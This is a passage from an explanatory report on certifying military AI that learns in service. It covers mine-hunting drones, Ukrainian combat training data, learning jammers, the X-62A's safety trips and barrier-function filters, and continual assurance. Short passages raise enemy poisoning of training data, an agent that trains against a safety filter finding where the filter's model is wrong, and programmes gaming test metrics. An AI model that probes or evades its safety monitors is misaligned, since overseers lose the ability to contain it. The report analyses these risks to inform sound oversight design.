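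Even so, AMMO had moved beyond demonstration by 2024, with the drones deployed in the Indo-Pacific and the Navy issuing production contracts. Campbell said the AI tools had allowed missions to finish two days sooner with ten fewer sailors. No public account gives the share of mines the models miss, before or after retraining. There is good reason to keep that figure secret, since it would help an enemy. But outsiders cannot tell from the speed of the updates whether the models have become safer to rely on.

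Sailors still review images, which protects against false alarms better than against missed mines. Suppose a search area contains 500 objects, of which 10 are mines. The old model flags 100 objects, including 9 mines. After retraining, it flags only 40, including 8 mines. If the sailors see only the flagged images, the update will look like a success because they have far less to check, even though it misses one more mine. The Navy could discover this by placing dummy mines at known positions and counting how many each version finds.

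Field retraining gives the Navy a simple protection against catastrophic forgetting. If a model retrained for the Gulf gets worse at finding Russian mines, engineers can store the Baltic version with its test results and reload it when the drone returns north. With online learning, the Navy could do this only if the drone saved its earlier weights before changing them.

The Navy's AI strategy of July 2026 may increase the pressure for speed because it measures progress by "Mean Time to Effect", the time from raw sensor data to a result in operations. Domino presents AMMO as a model for reducing this time and says the project also met strict accreditation requirements. But a programme could improve its score by shortening the tests, so the Navy would also need to report missed mines and false alarms, at least internally.

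### Ukraine's combat data

Mine-hunting drones are unarmed, so a bad update can harm people only if someone relies on the search results. Ukraine is using combat footage to train models for armed drones, on which a wrong identification can lead directly to an attack.

In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train drone software on Ukrainian battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). RBC-Ukraine quotes him as saying that the data includes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Ukraine keeps adding to the data, and companies train their models without direct access to sensitive databases.

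The ministry opened its training platform, Avengers Labs, to Ukrainian defence companies in August, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. In September it extended access to British companies, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies can take part and that the data must stay inside the protected system.

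Five million frames contain fewer than five million independent examples. If they came from 50,000 flights, each flight would contribute 100 frames on average, and many of those would show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle. A tester should therefore put all the frames from a flight in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model can score well by recognising a vehicle from a training frame taken a fraction of a second earlier in the same video.

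Keeping the data inside the platform protects Ukrainian secrets but makes independent review harder. A British reviewer could not take a copy away and repeat the test, so the two governments would have to agree on access, or Ukraine would have to run the reviewer's tests itself. Both governments would also need to keep a fixed test set, because scores on a changing collection are hard to compare. A model might appear to improve in October only because that month's footage was clearer.

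Combat footage also has gaps. Crews film the places and vehicles that interest them, so the footage may show far more armoured vehicles than ambulances, buses or tractors. As in the tyre scenario, that would leave little evidence about the danger to civilians. The enemy can also influence what the cameras see, and so could poison the training data.

The resulting models are meant for use at the front. Odessa Journal lists autonomous drone targeting and the detection of camouflaged equipment among AI systems already in use there. In *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defense reports that interceptor drones now autonomously destroy Shahed attack drones. Most drones still have pilots, however, according to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026). A pilot may notice that a model has picked the wrong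 vehicle, which lowers the risk from a bad update as long as the pilot keeps control until late in the attack.

These accounts describe field retraining in Ukraine: people collect and label images from recent combat, companies train new models on them, and drones can use those models on later flights. The accounts contain no example of a drone that retrains its own target classifier in the air. They also leave out how often a front-line drone receives a new model and which tests the model must pass first.

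### How a jammer can learn during a mission

Online learning is more practical in electronic warfare, because a jammer can often detect within seconds whether its last attempt worked. A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. A jammer tries to hide an aircraft by transmitting noise or false echoes. Engineers traditionally study enemy equipment and load the aircraft with prepared responses. This worked well when a new radar took years to develop, but software can now give a digital radar an unfamiliar signal.

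The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started two programmes to deal with this. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) was for radars, and Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) was for communications. A system of the kind DARPA describes for ARC works in a loop:

1. It senses the surrounding signals and isolates the unknown radar from other hostile, friendly and neutral transmitters.
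2. It classifies the threat. For example, the radar might be scanning the sky or already tracking the aircraft.
3. It creates a countermeasure and transmits it.
4. It measures the effect by watching how the radar's own transmissions change, then keeps the response or tries another.

DARPA's *BLADE* describes a similar process for radio networks, moving the development of countermeasures from the laboratory into the field.

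The contractors keep their algorithms secret, but a simple learning rule shows how the fourth step can change the third. Give each jamming technique *i* a score Qᵢ, which estimates how well it will work. After each attempt, update the score of the technique just used by

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ)

where r is 1 if the attempt seemed to work and 0 if it did not, and α controls the speed of learning. Suppose three techniques start with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and α is 0.5. The jammer tries the first one and fails, so its score drops to 0.3. It then tries the second, which works, and that score rises to 0.75. A second success takes it to 0.875. After three attempts the jammer strongly prefers a technique that its designers had ranked second, and nobody has approved the change.

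An image classifier on a drone has no equivalent of the reward r that a jammer learns from, because nobody tells it whether the vehicle was really a tank. But the jammer's r is only an estimate. If a radar stops tracking the aircraft, the jamming may have worked, or the radar's crew may have switched it off to avoid attack. An enemy who understood the system could teach the jammer to prefer useless signals by reacting as if they worked.

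A system that learns on board can still be under human control. *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, lists both autonomous and human-in-the-loop operation among ARC's requirements. The system should also store new countermeasures so that engineers can download them after the mission. A force could let each aircraft use what it learned until landing, then erase it from the aircraft and have engineers decide what to add to the shared playbook. The learning in flight would be online learning, and the engineers' update would be field retraining.

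### Testing the ability to learn

In February 2016, DARPA flew an aircraft carrying a BLADE system, built by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, against communications equipment the system had no advance knowledge of. This tested its ability to learn, whereas a test on known radars would show only that its preprogrammed responses work. In Defense News' *Pentagon looks to adaptive EW systems to thwart future adversaries* (2016), DARPA's Paul Tilghman calls the test successful but declines to give the success rate. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) reports Lockheed Martin's claim that the system could counter new threats in "minutes, not months".

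ARC went through laboratory tests first. BAE Systems, one of its contractors, reported success in a closed-loop environment, where the simulated threat reacts to the jammer. A recording of a radar would not react, so the jammer could learn nothing from it. The next phase was to include tests against more advanced radars, according to Mönch's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*. DARPA also planned a flight for 2018 in which the aircraft would face radars not in its playbook.

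As with the patrol munition's simulated patrols, these tests examine the learning process, so each unfamiliar radar counts as one trial. If a system defeated all 20 withheld radars, testers could be 95% confident that it would defeat at least 86% of similar ones. Radars that an enemy designs later, perhaps with this jammer in mind, may be too different for that estimate to apply.

A certifier also needs to know whether the jammer disrupts friendly and civilian systems. A jammer could defeat every radar in the trial by transmitting so much noise that friendly radios stopped working too. Testers should therefore place friendly and civilian transmitters nearby and measure the effect on them during every attempt, including the failed ones, since a learning jammer may try several signals before it finds one that works.

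BLADE is complete, and Tilghman said in 2016 that a military service, which he did not name, would develop it further. ARC was supposed to supply technology for advanced combat aircraft. Neither programme is publicly known to have put a jammer that learns in flight into regular service. In 2023 The War Zone still described electronic warfare equipment that updates itself in real time as the field's "holy grail".

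### Whether jammers deserve lighter checks

Paragraph 1.2.d(4) of Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel (equipment). The exemption would cover many jammers, whether they use a fixed set of techniques or learn during the mission.

There are good reasons to exempt jamming from senior review. A jammed radar usually works again once the jamming stops, whereas nobody can reverse an attack on the wrong vehicle. An aircraft may have only seconds to respond to a missile battery, and a long approval process could leave crews without protection against a new radar. The review also largely concerns human judgement over the use of force, which matters less when the target is a radar than when it is a group of people.

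However, the exemption depends on what the weapon does to equipment, and people who rely on that equipment can be seriously harmed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010) lists BLADE's intended targets as battlefield radios, command networks and the mobile phones used to set off roadside bombs. A jammer that learns to block those phones may also block calls to an ambulance. Jamming a command network could stop an order to cease fire from getting through. If the jammer fails but wrongly records a success, soldiers may drive past a bomb believing they are protected.

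Rare mistakes also add up when a system makes many choices. Suppose a jammer picks 500 signals to jam per mission, a force flies 20 missions a day, and one choice in 10,000 disrupts an important civilian service. The force should expect about one such disruption every day.

The directive retains some protection. An exempt jammer still needs a legal review and the tests in Section 3. Those tests are meant to give confidence that a weapon avoids unintended engagements, which the department defines broadly enough to include force against the wrong object. Commanders need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its category. But a jammer that learns to disrupt a hospital's radio is still applying non-lethal force to equipment, so it stays in the exempt category.

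Lighter policy review is reasonable for a jammer whose possible effects are narrow. Engineers can describe its output with a few numbers, such as frequency, power, direction and duration, and ordinary software can block forbidden values whatever the system learns. No equally simple rule can prevent a classifier from mistaking a trailer for a tank. Operators can also normally recover a jammer and its records after a mission, whereas a munition is destroyed when it attacks.

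These limits work best when enemy radars and civilian services use different frequencies. They are much less useful against a bomb trigger on a public phone network, where barring the jammer from the civilian frequency would also stop it from blocking the trigger. The department could keep the exemption for jammers with independently enforced limits and require a senior review for those that learn on frequencies civilians depend on. Neither kind should get weaker technical tests just because its signals don't kill anyone directly.

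### Why field retraining is more common

Public evidence suggests that field retraining is already part of military practice, while online learning of new targets or countermeasures is still mostly experimental. The Navy's drones and Ukraine's training platform both rely on people to turn new data into the next model. BLADE is a clear case of learning during a flight, but DARPA has disclosed only a demonstration, not use in service. Upavon probably belongs with field retraining, despite the phrase "live retraining". The US Air Force has updated target-recognition software on a U-2 spy plane in flight, according to The War Zone, but installing an update in flight does not require the aircraft to learn in flight.

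The true gap may be smaller, because companies advertise faster updates for mine-hunting drones while governments classify much of their work on jamming. A jammer that learns in service could easily remain unknown, so published cases are better evidence about target recognition than about electronic warfare.

The difference also has practical causes. Target recognition needs labels, which usually come from people, and a computer on the ground has more computing power than one in a small drone. A jammer gets quick feedback from the radar it is jamming and may not have time to wait for human input. Online learning would become more attractive for target recognition if enemies jammed the links that carry new models to drones, but the drones would still need a reliable way to label their sensor data.

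## Fixed safety limits around a learned pilot: the X-62A

Every update to a mine detector or a target classifier needs new tests because the approval covers only one model. Officials could instead certify fixed limits on what a machine may do and leave the learned software that operates within them uncertified. The approval should then remain valid after any change to that software, as long as the limits still hold. The US Air Force has flown a fighter in roughly this way since December 2022.

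The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its flight controls can imitate other aircraft, and since an upgrade in 2022 they can also take commands from AI software.

### Twenty-one flights

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in a dogfight (air combat within sight of the opponent). Developers trained the learned pilots, called agents, by reinforcement learning in simulators. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the developers added one before the live flights.

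Agents from four organisations first flew the aircraft in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences between live flight and the simulator. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights that month, including some for its own programme on longer-range combat.

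*Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (DefenseScoop, 2024) reports the Pentagon's count of 21 ACE test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to Kohler's report for the Air Force, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). That averages about 5,000 lines per flight, but lines of code are a poor measure of how much a neural network has changed, because retraining can alter every weight without changing any code.

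In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, first defensively, then offensively, then nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. Officials classified the results, so the public evidence is about how safely the X-62A flew, not how well it fought.

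The agents learned between flights and flew as frozen models. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes daily retraining, with engineers reprogramming the aircraft overnight. Sometimes they loaded an agent after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but DARPA and the Air Force describe no agent that updated its own weights in the air. The process therefore resembles very fast field retraining rather than online learning.

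*Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the four developers, describes one of the changes. Pilots complained that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added this constraint to the training, and the company reports that the agent flew more precisely and safely in the next tests.

### What kept the aircraft safe

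The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that engineers proved in the late 1990s and did not change during the 2022 upgrade. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Safety pilots can also disconnect an agent, though they never had to during the dogfights.

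Other safety rules depended on people or on the agents. Shield AI lists criteria for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The Pentagon reports that the team trained the agents to follow combat training rules and tested their compliance.

| Protection | What it covered | Does it work whatever the agent has learned? |
|---|---|---|
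| Safety trips | More than 200 limits on the aircraft | Yes |
| Safety pilots | Any behaviour they judged dangerous | Yes, if they react in time |
| Rules for breaking off a fight | Altitude and separation, among others | Yes, if someone enforces them |
| The agents' training | Flight envelope, collisions, weapons engagement zones, clear avenues of fire | No |

The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* says the safety trips also prevented improper weapons use, but the Pentagon's statement suggests that the agents learned to follow the weapons rules. The difference matters because retraining leaves the trips unchanged but can make an agent lose a learned rule through catastrophic forgetting.

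Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that every flight counted as "low risk", no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. An official on AFRL's programme said the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. Aviation software rules would have required separate evidence for each update.

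The agents' record could not have supported such an approval. If a single unchanging agent completes 21 flights without a pilot taking over, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that a pilot would have to take over on fewer than about 13% of its flights. These agents changed almost daily, so even that weak result applies to none of them. The case for letting them fly had to depend on the trips and the safety pilots.

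The X-62A's safety case also covered testing but not operational service. James Valpiani, then commandant of the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, said in DARPA's video about the flights that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers call the general method run-time assurance. In its simplest form, the Simplex design, it works like this:

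1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses sensor readings to check whether the aircraft could still recover if it carried out the command.
3. If it could, the command passes through unchanged.
4. If not, a switch gives control to a backup controller that is simple enough to verify thoroughly.
5. The untrusted controller gets control back only when the aircraft has regained a set margin of safety.

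Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s. ASTM International later set out the approach for aircraft in its standard F3269. Certifiers still have to examine the monitor, the switch and the backup closely, but these contain no learned parts and do not change when the learner does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this separation as a way to introduce advanced controllers sooner, since methods for verifying them have historically lagged behind by years or decades.

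The switching rule in the second step is the hard part. If the monitor waits until the aircraft reaches a limit, the backup may have no room left to recover, but if it switches too early, the backup will fly much of the mission. The right moment depends on what the backup can do, so a change to the aircraft's weight or engine may require a new switching rule even if the learner hasn't changed.

The F-16 already uses this idea, with a human as the untrusted controller. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system works without anyone having to certify the pilot's judgement, and it has saved several pilots, some of whom might have been unconscious.

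Run-time assurance monitors the aircraft's motion, while projection keeps an adaptive controller's gains within preset limits. The X-15's MH-96 kept its gains in range and still destroyed the aircraft. A run-time monitor could have disconnected the controller when the tail surfaces began to swing from end to end. But the monitor needs power and sensors that a fault affecting the controller cannot disturb. A monitor on a second computer would have been little help if the arcing probe had upset both computers.

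### A barrier at the altitude floor

Switching is abrupt, and an agent that flies close to a limit may trigger it repeatedly. A control barrier function restricts commands gradually as the limit approaches. The engineer chooses a function h(x) of the aircraft's state x that is positive when the aircraft is inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The safe set is therefore h(x) ≥ 0. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

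h' + c·h ≥ 0

where h' is the rate at which h changes and c is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h gets smaller it has to fall more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, then h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−ct), which never reaches zero.

For an altitude floor, let h be the height above the floor. Then h' is minus the rate of descent, and the condition becomes

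rate of descent ≤ c·h

With c = 0.2 per second, an aircraft may descend at no more than 60 m/s when it is 300 m above the floor and no more than 10 m/s at 50 m. An aircraft that starts at 300 m and obeys the rule will still be at least about 41 m above the floor after ten seconds, whatever its pilot or neural network commands.

This calculation assumes that the aircraft can change its rate of descent instantly. Suppose it can slow its descent by only 10 m/s each second. At 600 m the rule allows a descent of 120 m/s, but the aircraft would need 12 seconds and 720 m to level out. It would therefore descend below the floor even if it followed the rule for as long as it could.

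A better rule accounts for the rate, a, at which the aircraft can slow its descent. The aircraft needs v²/(2a) metres to stop descending from speed v, so at height h above the floor, v may not exceed √(2ah). With a = 10 m/s², the limit is about 110 m/s at 600 m and 32 m/s at 50 m. The simple rule was too loose high up and too strict near the floor. The better rule still does not account for wind, altimeter errors or the delay before the controls respond. At 32 m/s, a one-second delay would use up 32 of the last 50 metres.

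### Testing a barrier on the X-62A

The Air Force tried a filter of this kind on the X-62A in September 2024. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe five flights in which a human pilot, rather than an AI agent, tried to push the aircraft past its limits. They know of no earlier flight of a control barrier method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Their software, Guardrails, deals with limited acceleration by looking ahead. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at once, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest margin along the predicted path becomes the safety value h. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

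command = (1 − λ)·pilot + λ·backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a positive constant that sets how late the software intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Suppose λ is 0.75, the pilot commands 0.4 g to push the nose down, and the backup commands 1.2 g. The aircraft receives a command of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 g.

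The safety proof makes few assumptions about the pilot. It allows commands to change suddenly over time, so they could come from a network that has just updated its weights. However, a tiny change in the aircraft's state must not make the command jump, which could exclude an agent that chooses between a few fixed manoeuvres. With that exception, the proof would cover agents that learn online as well as frozen ones, without anyone having to examine the learning itself.

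The flights covered 14 test points. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between the two. In others, the pilot rolled hard towards a virtual fence and could not cross it. Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but the measured load on the aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The software had restricted the command, but the real controls overshot it because they were more complicated than the model, which a larger margin would fix.

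The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the floor. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly, which the software did not control. This is a problem because the proof depends on the backup turn, which the aircraft may be unable to make if it is too slow. The mathematical model treated the aircraft as a single point and left out wind.

A human pilot trying to defeat the filter is a demanding test, but can make only a few attempts. An agent that trains against the filter could make millions of attempts and might find a combination of speed and attitude where the model is wrong. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter around a neural network flying a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft. That network had learned to hold a steady course, not to search for weaknesses in the filter.

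### Flights up to 2026

ACE flights continued in 2024, and Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft on 2 May (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained in simulation had flown the X-62A through missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition. Test pilots were still on board and could disconnect the agent.

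Until recently, the agents did not have to find their opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A was not integrated with real-world sensors and did not face uncooperative adversaries. That began to change in April 2026 with a test called HAVE HEAT, in which an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026) identifies the target as a T-38 training jet.

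Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel test that installed an outside developer's agent and tried out safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Adjustable limits are practical because missions use different airspace. But officials must also control those settings, since even a perfectly verified monitor can't protect against someone entering the wrong minimum altitude.

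The method is also spreading to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, with no change to the jet's core software. A pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use a group of these aircraft to test agents for combat beyond visual range.

All these aircraft carry people who can take over, but the Air Force's planned combat drones will not. The X-62A's backup only has to steady the aircraft until a pilot can fly it home, while a drone's backup must also fly the aircraft home or crash it somewhere harmless. The X-62A's record is therefore good evidence for the first few seconds of a recovery on an uncrewed aircraft, but not for the rest of the recovery.

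### Where fixed limits work

Combat also makes the limits harder to choose and enforce. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for planned flights, assumed daylight, rehearsed scenarios and no adversary. In combat, an opponent who learned that an agent would not go below 10,000 feet could escape by diving to 9,000. An enemy could feed a drone false navigation signals, so that the monitor enforced a geographic boundary in the wrong place.

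Still, engineers can measure height, speed, position and time without relying on the learned model, so they can put firm limits on some functions of a weapon.

| Function | What a monitor can check | Can fixed limits contain what the system learns? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Height, speed, attitude, load | Yes, if a verified backup can recover the aircraft |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Distance and closing speed | Yes, for aircraft that its sensors can locate |
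| Searching | Area and time | Yes, while navigation is reliable |
| Jamming | Frequency, power, direction, duration | Yes for the signal, only partly for its effects |
| Releasing a weapon | Location, number of attacks, abort command | Only where, when and how often |
| Identifying a target | No direct measurement | No |
| Judging harm to civilians | No direct measurement of who is present | No, except by keeping the weapon away from them |

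A monitor could keep the patrol munition from the discussion of Directive 3000.09 inside its valley and make it return on time, but would not stop it from attacking a farm trailer there.

HAVE HEAT has the same limitation. An infrared sensor can guide a fighter towards a hot engine, and a barrier function can stop it from flying too close, but neither can establish whether the engine belongs to an enemy. The test didn't require this because the test team had sent up the target, a T-38, itself.

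Engineers could write a barrier function for target identity, for example by letting h be the probability that an object is a lawful target, minus some threshold. But the monitor would have to get that probability from a classifier. To stop unlawful attacks without blocking lawful ones, this classifier would have to be at least as good as the one it guards. If engineers had a verified classifier that good, they could use it to choose the targets.

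A weaker second classifier can still reduce errors. Suppose the munition's own classifier mistakes 1 trailer in 100 for an armoured vehicle, and a frozen guard makes the same mistake with 5 in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 trailer in 2,000. But errors on images are rarely independent. A trailer piled with tyres might fool both classifiers. If the guard misidentifies every trailer that the first classifier does, the combined error rate stays at 1 in 100. The guard will also veto some correct attacks. If it recognises only 80% of tanks, it will block a fifth of the attacks on them.

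A physical measurement can sometimes almost establish what a target is. No airliner flies at 800 m/s, so a ship's defences could refuse to fire at anything slower and still engage fast missiles. A guard could also veto attacks on aircraft that send a valid friendly identification signal, though the lack of a signal would not prove that an aircraft was hostile. Such measurements are rarely enough on land, where a tank and a tractor can move at the same speed along the same road. Even correct identification isn't always enough, because a tank crew that is surrendering is no longer a lawful target.

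An airworthiness authority could therefore accept a learning autopilot inside well-tested limits, perhaps even one that learned in flight. Weapons reviewers, however, still need evidence about the classifier wherever civilians may be present. A frozen guard, meaning a learned model that can veto attacks but is not itself retrained, is least useful when the classifier urgently needs retraining. If the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and engineers retrain the classifier to recognise the altered tanks, a guard trained on the old ones may veto every attack. The engineers would then have to update the guard too and test two learned models instead of one.

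## Monitoring and recertifying a system while it learns

Fixed limits cannot stop a learning classifier from mistaking a trailer for a tank, so certifiers who want to let one keep learning have to keep checking the classifier itself. Two published designs are meant to make this practical. The US Navy's prototype for carrier decks monitors a model and retrains it when its performance drops. A proposal from two American universities would widen or narrow a system's permitted uses as evidence comes in.

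### The Navy's design

The prototype by Goodman and colleagues contains several image classifiers, called experts, each trained on a different set of images. For every new image, each expert gives an answer and a set of trust scores. Some scores, such as the gap between the expert's two highest-rated options, measure how decisive the answer was. Others measure how closely the image resembles the expert's training images. Another network, the manager, weighs the answers by these scores and chooses one. Its training included images on which no expert should be trusted, so that it could learn to reject every answer.

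One of the resemblance scores comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. If x is the original image and x̂ the rebuilt one, a common measure of the error is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

which adds up the squared differences between their pixels. An autoencoder gets good at rebuilding only the kind of image it trained on, so a large error suggests that conditions have changed. Nobody has to label the image first.

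Retraining can start when no expert's scores reach a preset tolerance, or when a run-time monitor detects that the system has failed to meet a performance requirement. The software then labels the new images itself and retrains the experts on them. The monitor can also alert users or shut the system down.

Two further components deal with certification. A predictor generates images like those the system will probably receive next and simulates the system's performance on them. A certifier uses the results to estimate whether the system will keep meeting its requirements for a given period, and when it is likely to fail. An approval could then have an expiry date based on that forecast.

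### What the Navy has tested

Goodman and colleagues added random noise to the rotated digits described earlier. They trained autoencoders on four ranges of angles, such as 0 to 10 degrees, and tested them on digits rotated by up to 100 degrees. The reconstruction error was larger for angles outside the training range and grew with distance from that range. On this simple task, the software could detect changed data without labels.

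The experts began with digits rotated by 0 to 20 degrees, and the angle then increased at each step. Retraining made no significant difference when the data was "quickly changing." When the data was "slowly changing," retraining kept accuracy up well beyond the original range, as long as the software also replaced its old training images quickly. When it replaced them slowly or did not retrain, confidence fell and the monitor raised an alarm.

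These trials do not establish how fast conditions can change before retraining falls behind. The angle rose by 10 degrees per step in the "quick" trials and by 5 to 20 degrees in the "slow" ones, so the two rates overlap, and the researchers ran each set only three times.

Goodman and colleagues leave experiments on the predictor and the certifier for future work, so the design's answer to the certification problem has no experimental support. The predictor generates future images using a model that learned from the initial data. It might produce plausible digits at a slightly steeper angle, but it has no basis for producing a disguise that an enemy has not yet used.

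The monitor creates another problem for certifiers, whether or not it learns. If its autoencoder stays fixed, the monitor will keep raising alarms in conditions the classifier has since learned to handle. If the autoencoder retrains along with the classifier, certifiers have two changing models to approve. The X-62A's safety trips avoid this problem because they contain nothing that learns.

### Widening permission one context at a time

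Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, would replace a single yes-or-no approval with a list of permitted pairs, each consisting of a use and a context. A delivery drone might have permission to carry parcels in suburbs but not in cities. Regulators and designers would revise the list throughout the drone's life, using a model with four components:

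- modules, which are the parts of the system and what each one does
- contexts, in which the system should be able to work
- mappings, which specify what counts as successful behaviour in each context
- variations, which are changes in the surroundings that the system should tolerate

Testing has three stages, and a system can move back to an earlier one when testers learn something unexpected.

| Stage | Conditions | Aim | Delivery drone |
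|---|---|---|---|
| Early-phase | Laboratory | Check that the modules behave as intended and build a model of the system | Simulate the streets as a grid |
| Transitional | Realistic or real settings, under close control | Look for conditions in which it fails | Fly in an industrial park with little traffic |
| Confirmatory | Permitted uses and contexts, under supervision | Measure reliability and check that it does what users want | Make supervised deliveries |

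In the paper's example, the drone must land wherever it is if it loses its radio connection. An incident occurs if it lands where a ground delivery robot is. At each step, the drone loses its connection with probability p₁, and once it has landed it reconnects with probability p₂. Bakirtzis and colleagues first assume that the two probabilities are equal, since both should depend on signal strength. Their software calculates that the drone will complete its delivery without an incident at least about 93% of the time.

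A simplified version shows why that assumption matters. Suppose that at each step on the ground there is a probability r that the robot arrives, and if it doesn't, the drone may reconnect and leave. The chance that the robot arrives first is

q = r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − p₂))

and the chance of an incident on a flight of ten steps is

1 − (1 − p₁q)¹⁰

With r = 0.02, p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.2, the risk is about 4.5%. If concrete buildings block the signal and raise p₁ to 0.3, the risk rises to about 25%. If p₁ stays at 0.05 but reconnecting becomes harder and p₂ falls to 0.05, the risk triples from 4.5% to about 14%. A team that measured only how often the drone lost its signal would miss this second increase.

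Once trials show that p₁ and p₂ differ, the designers recalculate with the model. They might permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15, which could include suburbs but exclude cities. To add cities, they could fit a better radio, install more signal masts or let the drone land on roofs, where the robot cannot go. Landing on roofs would make deliveries safe whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, but the drone might have to wait so long for the robot to move that its battery could run out.

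This is a sensible way to extend an approval, and like Kwik's iterative legal review, it treats the first decision as provisional. But the example leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the drone's software does not learn in service. Only the designers learn more, about the place where it flies. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their scheme to drug approval, in which regulators first allow a medicine for a few uses and later for more, but the medicine's chemistry stays the same in every trial.

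Suppose an air force clears a reconnaissance drone for use over desert after 300 flights without a serious error, then tests it on 300 flights over farmland. If the drone retrains on the farmland images, the desert results will apply to an older version by the time the new trials end. Unless the air force repeats the desert tests, it will have current evidence only for farmland. Besides use and context, the certificate would need to specify either the version tested or the limits within which the drone may learn.

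### Assurance cases that change in service

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme addressed the same problem on a larger scale. It started from the observation that existing methods assume a deployed system "does not learn and evolve". DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the goal as continual assurance, in which engineers provide provisional evidence at the design stage, then monitor and update it while the system operates.

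The evidence would go into an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim, such as "the vehicle will avoid collisions", to the tests and analyses that support it. An ordinary assurance case is finished before the system enters service, but in a dynamic one, some evidence counts only under certain conditions. For example, a test in good visibility might support the claim only while the camera has a clear view. If fog comes in, the software withdraws that evidence and the vehicle slows down or stops.

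*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) set out illustrative targets for the programme. Monitoring was to use no more than 10% of a system's computing resources by the last phase. The number of conditional pieces of evidence was to grow from 10 to 1,000, and the physical trials needed were to fall from 10,000–100,000 to a thousandth of that.

Teams demonstrated their first tools on a small aircraft, an Army vehicle and an underwater vehicle. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the aircraft detected and steered around an obstacle while taxiing, and stopped when something obscured its camera. DARPA does not say that any of the three vehicles retrained itself during the tests. Neema, who managed the programme, said important work remained before real-world deployment.

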